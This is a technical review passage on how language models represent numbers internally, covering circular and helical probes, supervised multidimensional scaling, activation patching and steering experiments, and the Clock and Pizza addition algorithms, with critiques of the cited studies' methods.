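Modell also added multiples of φ(z) to the vectors for 1,400 works. This made the model more likely to give a release year within two years of the target, with the largest effects at layers 8 and 14 and almost none from layer 20 on. The result supports the claim that the directions the probe found affect the model's output. It is weaker evidence for the curve's exact shape, because Modell compared the modified runs with unmodified ones, not with runs steered along a straight line.

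Modell names modular arithmetic as a possible application but reports no test on integers. Several of the method's assumptions would need attention there:

- **Smoothness.** The default penalty depends on the squared second derivative, so it is 10,000 times as large for a wave of period 10 as for one of period 100 with the same amplitude. The method chooses the strength of the penalty separately for each feature, which helps, but a basis of sines and cosines or of digit indicators would suit integers better.
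- **Sample size.** Modell suggests that the largest models might need tens of thousands of examples, or a preliminary PCA. A model has only one embedding per number. Placing numbers in many different sentences would supply more vectors, but the test set should then contain numbers that are missing from the fit altogether, not just new sentences.
- **Independence.** The rest of the sentence must not depend on z. Ordinary text breaks this rule, since round numbers are more common in prices and estimates.

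Even a perfect fit would include everything that depends on n, such as how often the number occurs in text.

*Linear field probes*, another approach without a preset curve, start from an ordinary classifier for a list of values and examine how its weight vectors change from one value to the next. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) applied them to Llama 3.2 1B as it read long sequences of random numbers. They trained the probes to recognise the mean of the distribution, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. Nearby means had similar weight vectors, and the researchers could estimate the vector for 350 from those for 300 and 400. Moving the model's activation vectors along a fitted spline preserved the spread of its predictions better than moving them in a straight line.

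These curves describe the mean that the model infers from a sequence, so they aren't evidence about how it encodes a single number. But the same check would work for units digits. If the digits lie on a circle, the weight vectors for neighbouring digits should have a cosine similarity of about 0.81, and those for digits five apart about −1. If the model instead uses ten perpendicular digit vectors, every pair should have the same similarity, about −0.11 after centring.

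### Supervised multidimensional scaling

Another way to avoid committing to one curve is to test several. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, describe a method that does this, which first appeared under the title *Shape Happens*. The researcher specifies each shape by the distance it implies between any two labels. For a circle, with labels scaled to run from 0 to 1, this is the straight-line distance between two points on its edge. The method then has three steps:

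1. Classical multidimensional scaling turns the table of ideal distances into a set of target points.
2. Ridge regression finds the linear map W that best sends the model's vectors to these points.
3. On held-out examples, a score called stress measures how far the mapped distances are from the ideal ones:

S = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

Tiblias and colleagues tried seven shapes: a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, two kinds of circle, and equally spaced clusters. Their prompts described three people's actions and asked, for example, who took a bus first. The scores below are for three kinds of label in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Each score is −log S, so higher is better.

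| Label | Circle | Semicircle | Line | Logarithmic line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar dates | **2.21** | 2.04 | 1.73 | 1.31 |
| Durations | 1.58 | 1.65 | 1.63 | **2.71** |
| Events of the 20th century | 1.67 | **2.07** | 1.91 | 1.85 |

The ranking is plausible, since the calendar repeats, unlike the century. The logarithmic result for durations is less secure because, as Tiblias and colleagues point out, the durations in the prompts were spaced roughly logarithmically. The shape also depended on the question. When the prompt asked who had acted in a particular season, the representations of the dates at the end of the prompt formed clusters instead of a circle.

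The scores for different shapes were often close together. Tiblias and colleagues used 500 bootstrap samples to separate them, but this shows only that the differences are stable, not that scores are comparable across shapes. If a map ignored the labels and put every pair of points the same distance apart, its best possible score with evenly spread labels would be 1.66 for a circle, 1.27 for a semicircle and 1.10 for a line. The circle scores highest because its distances vary less relative to their average. Researchers should therefore compare each shape's score with the same shape's score on shuffled labels.

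They ran such a control, but only for the best shape in each task. For dates, shuffling cut the circle's score in Llama 3.2 3B from 1.93 to 1.00. For times of day in Qwen 2.5 3B, a circle was again the best of the seven shapes, but shuffling hardly changed its score, from 1.04 to 0.98, so ranking first does not show that a shape fits.

For units digits, the circular version of this method is a circular probe with a different score, so ten perpendicular digit vectors would again fit perfectly, with a stress of 0. The correct description of these vectors is the cluster shape, but the method would choose the circle. Tiblias and colleagues used three dimensions, which can hold only four equally spaced clusters, so the cluster shape's stress for ten digits would be at least 0.18. Dividing the digits by 9 instead of 10 when scaling the labels would also be a mistake, because it would put 0 and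 9 at the same point on the circle.

Neither the helix nor the digit table was among the seven shapes, but both are easy to add. Their squared distances between numbers i and j are

helix: s²(i − j)² + Σ_T 4r_T² sin²(π(i − j)/T)

digit table: a² if the units digits differ, plus b² if the tens digits differ

where s is the spacing along the line, r_T is the radius of each circle, and a and b are the distances between digits in each table. The table needs 18 dimensions instead of three. Without noise, reading the shapes from the vectors and predicting the vectors from the shapes would give these results:

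| True encoding | Read helix from vectors | Read table from vectors | Predict vectors from helix | Predict vectors from table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | succeeds | fails | succeeds | nearly succeeds |
| Digit table with perpendicular vectors | nearly succeeds | succeeds | explains about 44% | succeeds |

Reading a helix from the vectors and predicting the vectors from a table succeed or nearly succeed in both cases. The informative tests are whether the full digit table can be read from the vectors and how much of the vectors' variance the helix leaves unexplained.

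## Causal tests of whether the model uses the encoding

A model may not use an encoding even if a curve fits its number vectors well, so researchers also change the vectors while the model runs and measure how its answer changes. They have replaced vectors with fitted ones, removed parts of them, edited single digits, and applied directions found in one task to another. The results are good evidence that several models use periodic encodings when they add, but much weaker evidence about the exact shape of the encoding or the algorithm that uses it.

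### Patching in a fitted vector

Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to test the helix they had fitted to GPT-J's number vectors. Suppose that the clean prompt asks for 37 + 25 and the corrupted prompt asks for 14 + 25. The test then has three steps:

1. Run GPT-J on the corrupted prompt and record its score (logit) for 62, the answer to the clean prompt.
2. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one layer replace the vector for 14 with the fitted vector for 37.
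3. Subtract the first score for 62 from the second. This is the logit difference.

They averaged the result over 100 pairs of prompts, using only prompts that GPT-J answered correctly without a patch. For comparison, they patched in the real vector for 37, its first nine principal components, a fit with the four circles but no line, and a ninth-degree polynomial in n. These are the logit differences at each method's best layer:

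| Task | Real vector | Helix | Circles | Polynomial | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 3.09 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 4.84 | 6.65 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 2.98 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the real vector's effect, more than the PCA approximation had. The first nine principal components explain at least as much of the vectors' variance as any other nine-dimensional approximation, so the helix must have kept parts with less variance that matter more for the answer. The units digit is a likely candidate, since the circles with short periods have small radii. The polynomial's low score is consistent with this, because a ninth-degree polynomial is too smooth to encode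 the units digits of 100 numbers.

Adding the line to the circles raised the score only from 6.83 to 7.21. This is weak evidence about whether GPT-J uses a line, because the circle with period 100 already gives every number from 0 to 99 its own position.

The comparison with PCA was still uneven because Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix using the numbers' values as labels, while PCA uses no labels. They fitted the polynomial with the same labels, but it was a weak baseline. A stronger baseline would be a helix with different periods, or eight functions that describe the tens and units digits without circles.

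In the controls described earlier, shuffling the numbers before the fit removed the causal effect, and the helix and the circles still beat PCA on held-out numbers. A digit table could also pass both controls.

PCA did better than the helix on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation, so GPT-J's vectors contain something useful for these tasks that the helix leaves out. In integer division, the polynomial did exactly as well as the helix, so the circles apparently added nothing beyond a smooth code for size.

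The results for a mod 2 show a weakness in the measure. A ninth-degree polynomial can't separate even from odd numbers over this range, yet its patches had 90% of the real vector's effect. They probably raised the scores for 0 and 1 alike. The logit difference can't detect this because it counts only the correct answer's gain. A stricter measure would compare the score for 62 with the scores for close wrong answers such as 61, 52 and 72.

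### Preserving the answer without matching the format

If a fitted vector restores the answer, it must contain the necessary information in a form that later layers can read. It doesn't follow that the model itself arranges numbers on a helix. Suppose that the model uses a lookup table for the units digit, with ten perpendicular unit vectors, and that later layers choose the digit with the largest dot product. The helix's circles of periods 10, 5 and 2, together with the average vector, cover six of the table's ten dimensions. Replacing U[7] with the helix's fit would give these dot products:

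| Digit | 7 | 6 or 8 | 5 or 9 | 4 or 0 | 3 or 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.10 | −0.22 | 0.10 | 0 |

The model would still read the digit as 7 by a wide margin, although its own encoding has no preferred circle. It would read the tens digit less reliably, because only the line and the circle of period 100 describe that digit. Counting how often patched runs are wrong by 1 and by 10 could therefore help distinguish a table from a helix.

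Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the fits had a much larger effect at the output of GPT-J's first layer than at the token embeddings. A curve fitted to the embeddings is thus a poor substitute for them, perhaps because the first layer uses details of each number's embedding that don't lie on the curve.

### Removing frequencies and directions

Zhou and colleagues tested the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL by filtering the outputs of its modules. For each output, the filter finds the closest vector that contributes nothing at the chosen frequencies to the scores of the candidate answers from 0 to 520. One filter removed low frequencies, with periods longer than 10.4, and the other removed the high ones. The filters reduced the model's accuracy from 99.7% to these values:

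| Modules filtered | Low frequencies removed | High frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The mistakes fit the roles that Zhou and colleagues had proposed. Removing low frequencies from the MLPs produced answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right units digit. Removing high frequencies from the attention modules produced smaller errors, of less than 6. So the MLPs mainly supply the approximate size of the answer, and the attention modules supply much of the units digit.

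The fall in accuracy after removing high frequencies is weaker evidence that the model uses particular circles. Any model that scores 108 well above 107 and 109 needs high-frequency components in its output scores, however it encodes numbers internally. The filter also removed more than 400 sine and cosine functions, only seven of which have periods 2, 2.5, 5 or 10. A more specific test would remove just those seven and compare the fall in accuracy with the fall from removing seven others at nearby frequencies.

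Kantamneni and Tegmark removed the helix's directions from GPT-J's residual stream at the first number. This hurt addition about as much as removing the whole vector, so these few directions contain most of what the model needs from that number. But they include the helix's linear component and its period-100 circle, so the experiment doesn't test the encoding of the units digit on its own. Removing the same number of other directions with similar variance would show how much of the damage was specific to the helix.

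### When removing something has no effect

The results for GPT-2-XL also illustrate why a null result is hard to interpret, since the attention modules and MLPs can each partly make up for the other's loss of high frequencies. Removing high frequencies from the MLPs alone lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, but removing them from the MLPs after removing them from the attention modules lowered it by another 51 points.

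A model may also have backup components that are normally inactive but take over when researchers remove another component. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites earlier evidence of such components.

To show that periodic structure in the embeddings goes unused, a researcher would therefore have to do several things:

1. Give all residue classes the same average embedding, and check with a new probe that the residue is no longer decodable.
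2. Look for the residue again after the first few layers. Every number still has its own embedding, so a layer could look up the units digit afresh. If it does, the test has to remove the residue there too.
3. Measure the probabilities of the answers as well as accuracy, because a confident model can lose some evidence without changing its answer.
4. Remove equally many directions that the model is known to use, to confirm that the test can detect a loss.

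If none of the four steps hurts the model's performance, and moving the embeddings to a different residue doesn't change its answers, the model probably doesn't use the structure for that task.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found circles that come close to this description. They trained small networks on addition modulo 59, and one network had six clear circles in its embeddings. When the researchers kept only three of them, the network answered 99.7% of questions correctly. With only the other three, it answered 16.7% correctly, well above the 1.7% expected from guessing. Those three circles therefore still held some usable information but contributed little to the network's answers. Zhong and colleagues suspect that they formed early in training to compensate for weaknesses in the first three and stayed visible after the network stopped relying on them.

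### Flipping one digit

Editing an encoding allows a sharper prediction than removing it, because the answer should change to one particular number. Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =", which it normally answers by repeating the number. At layer 3, they took the plane of the circular probe for one digit and reversed the vector's component in that plane. Half a turn around the circle adds 5 to the digit, so flipping the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. They repeated this for every digit of the numbers from 0 to 999:

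| Digit flipped | Exactly as intended | Close | Random numbers that would be close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% | about 19% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% | about 2% |
| Units | 15% | 50% | about 0.3% |

The last column allows the edited digit to be off by 1, as in one of their examples of close results. A random replacement would be exactly right 0.1% of the time. The flips therefore affect the chosen digit far more specifically than chance would, although the close results for the hundreds digit are less impressive than the others.

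Levy and Geva also tried moving the vector along a straight number line to a target value, which gave the exact result in less than 1% of cases. Counting only exact results favours the digit edits, because a linear edit accurate to a percent or two would usually miss the exact number. They do not report how often the linear edit came close.

Most flips still failed to give the exact result. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may have other representations of the number, or that some information leaves the number's position before layer 3. A separate parity code could also explain the failures for the units digit. Changing 5 to 0 makes an odd number even, but reversing the period-10 circle would leave that parity code unchanged. A model that used both codes might end up with 1 or 9 instead of 0. Editing both codes together would test this.

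The size of the edit affects what it can show about the circle. Levy and Geva scaled the reversed component by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. Suppose again that the model uses a lookup table with perpendicular vectors and picks the digit with the largest dot product. If s is the scaling factor and the original digit is 7, then digit r scores

score(r) = δ − ((1 + s)/5) · cos(36° × (7 − r))

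where δ is 1 for r = 7 and 0 for every other digit. After a plain reversal (s = 1), 7 scores 0.6 and 2 scores only 0.4, so the model still reads 7. At s = 19, 7 scores −3 and 2 scores 4, so the digit flips just as it would on a circle. On a real circle, a plain reversal is enough to turn 7 into 2. The smallest factor that flips a digit would therefore reveal more about the encoding than the largest factor the model can tolerate.

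### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues showed that an intervention can work even if the model never uses the direction that the researcher edits. To patch along a unit vector v from run A into run B, the researcher computes

patched B = B + (v·A − v·B) · v

Suppose a vector has two coordinates. The first differs between the runs, but no later layer uses it. The second could change the output, but it is zero in both runs. For instance, let A = (1, 0), B = (−1, 0) and v = (1, 1)/√2. The patch adds (1, 1) to B and produces (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, so the output changes. A researcher who saw only this change would conclude that v encodes the variable.

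Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in the hidden layers of MLPs, in tasks that required tracking names in a sentence or recalling facts. The problem is especially likely in these layers because many directions in them have no effect on the MLP's output. They argue that it is less likely when patching the residual stream. The helix and digit experiments both used interventions on the residual stream, and the helix experiment replaced the whole vector instead of patching along one direction.

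Digit edits can push a vector far outside its normal range, so the edited vector should be compared with the model's own vector for the target number. If flipping the tens digit of 375 moves the vector close to the model's vector for 325, there is no need to suppose that the edit works through a dormant pathway. Scaling a component by 19 is unlikely to bring the vector that close.

### Month questions that the model solves in base 10

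A harder test of an encoding is whether it also predicts the effects of interventions in a task that was not used to find it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on Llama 3.1 8B with questions like "What month is six months after August?" The model appears to compute 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 to February, rather than add on a circle of period 12, even though its vectors for the months form a circle.

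Feucht and colleagues first used gradient descent to find small subspaces of the residual stream that carry each task's result. At layer 18, patching the result of "6 + 8 =" into a month question made the model answer February. Such patches gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Patching a month question into an addition prompt produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never produced a month.

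The sums 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but patching them into an addition prompt gave different numbers. On a circle of period 12, they would be the same point, so the patched subspace must encode more than the month. When the model answered questions such as "twenty months after October" wrongly, patching still recovered the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

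They then trained linear probes on addition alone to predict the sine and cosine of the sum for every period up to 150. The probes reliably decoded periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They used the probes' directions to change the sums in the calendar and clock questions. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, and changing it to 6 should change the answer from July to June. In all the tasks, the model's outputs shifted towards the intended targets.

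This is stronger evidence of use than patching within a subspace optimized by gradient descent for its effect on the output, because the probes were trained only to predict sines and cosines, and never on month questions. The test wasn't completely independent, though, because the researchers chose which periods to edit in each task based on their overlap with the subspaces from the patching experiments.

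The edits also needed a scaling factor of 10, which Feucht and colleagues take as a sign that these features alone may not fully override later computation. The factor is hard to interpret because each step followed a probe's direction scaled to length 1, so its effect on the probe's reading also depends on the size of the probe's weights. A factor of 10 therefore didn't necessarily make the edited circles ten times their normal size.

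Addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's total. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero left it at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups that respond with different periods, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. Two of them encode parity, and removing only these two shifted probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. The broad frequency filters used on GPT-2-XL couldn't isolate a single period like this.

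Circular probes found the circle of months at the word for the month in every layer tested. At the end of the prompt, where the model does the addition, they didn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. The probes were limited to the first five principal components, so they could have missed a circle that accounts for little of the variance. Even so, together with the patching results, these findings suggest that the circle is part of how the model represents months but not how it adds to them.

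### Steering along a curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied the same model at layer 28, after the circle for the answer has emerged. They averaged the vectors for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Then they moved the model's vector from one answer to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. Moving along the curve from Monday to Thursday took the output through Tuesday and Wednesday in order, while straight paths tended to make the output jump between days that aren't neighbours.

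They also fitted a curve to the model's normal output probabilities and measured how far the steered outputs strayed from it:

| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

In the reverse test, the researchers started from the output probabilities and searched for vectors that would move them along their normal curve. These vectors lay closer to the original curve than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 for weekdays, compared with 0.42 for the line. The result was weaker for ages, the only task with numbers as answers, at 0.47 against 0.24. The curve for ages was also open, so it isn't evidence for circular digits.

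These experiments show that the last few layers respond to the order of answers along the curve, but they provide less evidence about the curve between those answers. The fitted curve runs through or near the average vector for each intermediate day, so we would expect the output to pass through those days. Straight segments joining consecutive days' averages would visit the same points, and comparing the two paths would show whether the curvature matters. The seven output steps that Gupta and colleagues found in earlier layers suggest that it may not. Sarfati and colleagues worked with inferred means, which can vary continuously, so a smooth path is more plausible in their case.

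Layer 28 also comes well after the model has computed the sum at layer 18. Steering there can change the model's answer, but it can't show that the model used the circle to calculate the sum.

### Two algorithms that start from the same circle

Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that GPT-J adds numbers with the Clock algorithm, which adds angles the way the networks trained on addition modulo 113 do. In their account, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn this into an answer. Patching supports part of this account, since at some layers a nine-function helix for a + b reproduced the effect of the last token's vector better than 27 principal components did.

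But a circle for the inputs and another for the sum don't determine how a model gets from one to the other. Zhong and colleagues found that a second algorithm, which they call Pizza, starts from the same circular embeddings. The Clock multiplies the coordinates of a and b. The Pizza averages their points:

½(cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2)

½(sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · sin(w(a+b)/2)

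Here w is 2πk/59 for a circle of frequency k. The average lies on a line through the centre, and the direction of that line depends on a + b. Its distance from the centre depends on a − b. The network then uses absolute values, which are easy for an MLP to compute, to turn this point into scores for each candidate answer c. The two algorithms give almost the same formula:

Clock: cos w(a+b−c)

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c)

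The extra factor is zero when a and b are directly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all average to the centre, although their sums are different. A network can still distinguish such sums by using several circles, because a pair that is opposite on one circle usually isn't opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. The first compares how small changes to the vectors for a and for b affect the correct answer's score. The two effects match in a Pizza but generally differ in a Clock. Their similarity was 99% in a network without ordinary attention and 33% in a standard transformer. The second measure is the share of the variation in correct answers' scores that remains among pairs with the same difference a − b. It was 0.17 in the network without ordinary attention and 0.85 in the transformer,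 as expected if the former uses a Pizza and the latter a Clock.

A similar test should be possible in GPT-J. If the model used a Pizza with period 10, the circle for a + b would be smallest when the units digits of a and b are five apart, as in 37 + 42. With a Clock, the circle's size wouldn't depend on the difference between the digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the trigonometric step in the model, and that the Clock might be only one of several methods it uses.

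### Shared circles or separate rules?

The evidence for the Clock is weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. The helix for a had a strong causal effect there too, but the helix for a + b at the last token had less effect than in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggested that this might be because Llama's gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two signals, could support other algorithms.

Feucht and colleagues found that in the calendar and clock questions, about 17 of the 28 addition neurons received one number through the first signal and the other through the second, so they could multiply information about the two directly. In plain addition, all 28 neurons mixed both numbers in both signals. They also found periods of 20 and 50, which the earlier helix left out. This omission may be another reason for the helix's weaker effect.

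*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues instead that language models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of neurons that each follow a simple rule. For example, one late-layer neuron falls under two rules, for results that match 005 and for results from 4 to 6. The ten number tokens the neuron promotes most include 5, 05 and 005, but also 948 and 891, so the rules describe only part of what it does.

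Explanations based on digit rules and on circles may be more compatible than they seem. A neuron that receives the signal cos(36° × (n − 5)) and fires only when the signal is near its maximum responds to numbers that end in 5. This neuron follows a rule about the units digit, and it is also part of a circle formed with neurons tuned to other digits.

Rotating the units-digit circle by 36° could distinguish a shared circle from separate rules. Every neuron that reads the circle should respond as if the last digit were one higher, while neurons with independent rules wouldn't have to change together. The steering results favour shared circles at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, where the outputs of the neurons in each group also add up to a vector at roughly the correct angle. A rule such as "from 4 to 6" has no period, so it could operate alongside the circles. GPT-J may also use both. When Kantamneni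 and Tegmark replaced the inputs to its most important neurons with fitted linear and periodic functions, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.
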